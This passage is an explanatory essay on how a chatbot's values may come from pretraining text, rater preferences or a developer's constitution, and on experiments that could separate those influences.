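Suppose a user admits lying to a friend, and a chatbot urges him to apologise. It could have learned this from millions of forum posts in its pretraining text. Raters might have preferred such answers, or the developer might have asked for honesty in a written constitution. All three could produce the same reply, and we can't tell them apart by comparing the finished chatbot with people.

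The three influences also aren't independent. Developers decide which text to keep, whom to hire as raters and what to ask them. Companies may also train a new model on an older chatbot's answers, which already reflect all three. Even a difference between two base models may reflect how their developers filtered the text more than what its writers valued.

To separate the influences, researchers would need to change one at a time. They could pretrain several models on different people's writing, then give them identical post-training with examples that no chatbot had written. They could also post-train copies of one base model with different raters or constitutions. Midtraining experiments have varied the text in this way, but mostly with invented documents about AIs. The studies of reward models and polite remarks used the same preference data but compared different companies' models, which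 differ in much more than their training text.

Researchers would also need to know what the writers valued. They could collect writing from people who had filled in a questionnaire about their values and made real choices about money or fairness. They could then pretrain models on the writing of different groups of these people, give every model the same post-training, and test the models without asking them to play a character. If each model's choices were closer to its own group's choices than to those of the other groups, the text would be the likely cause.
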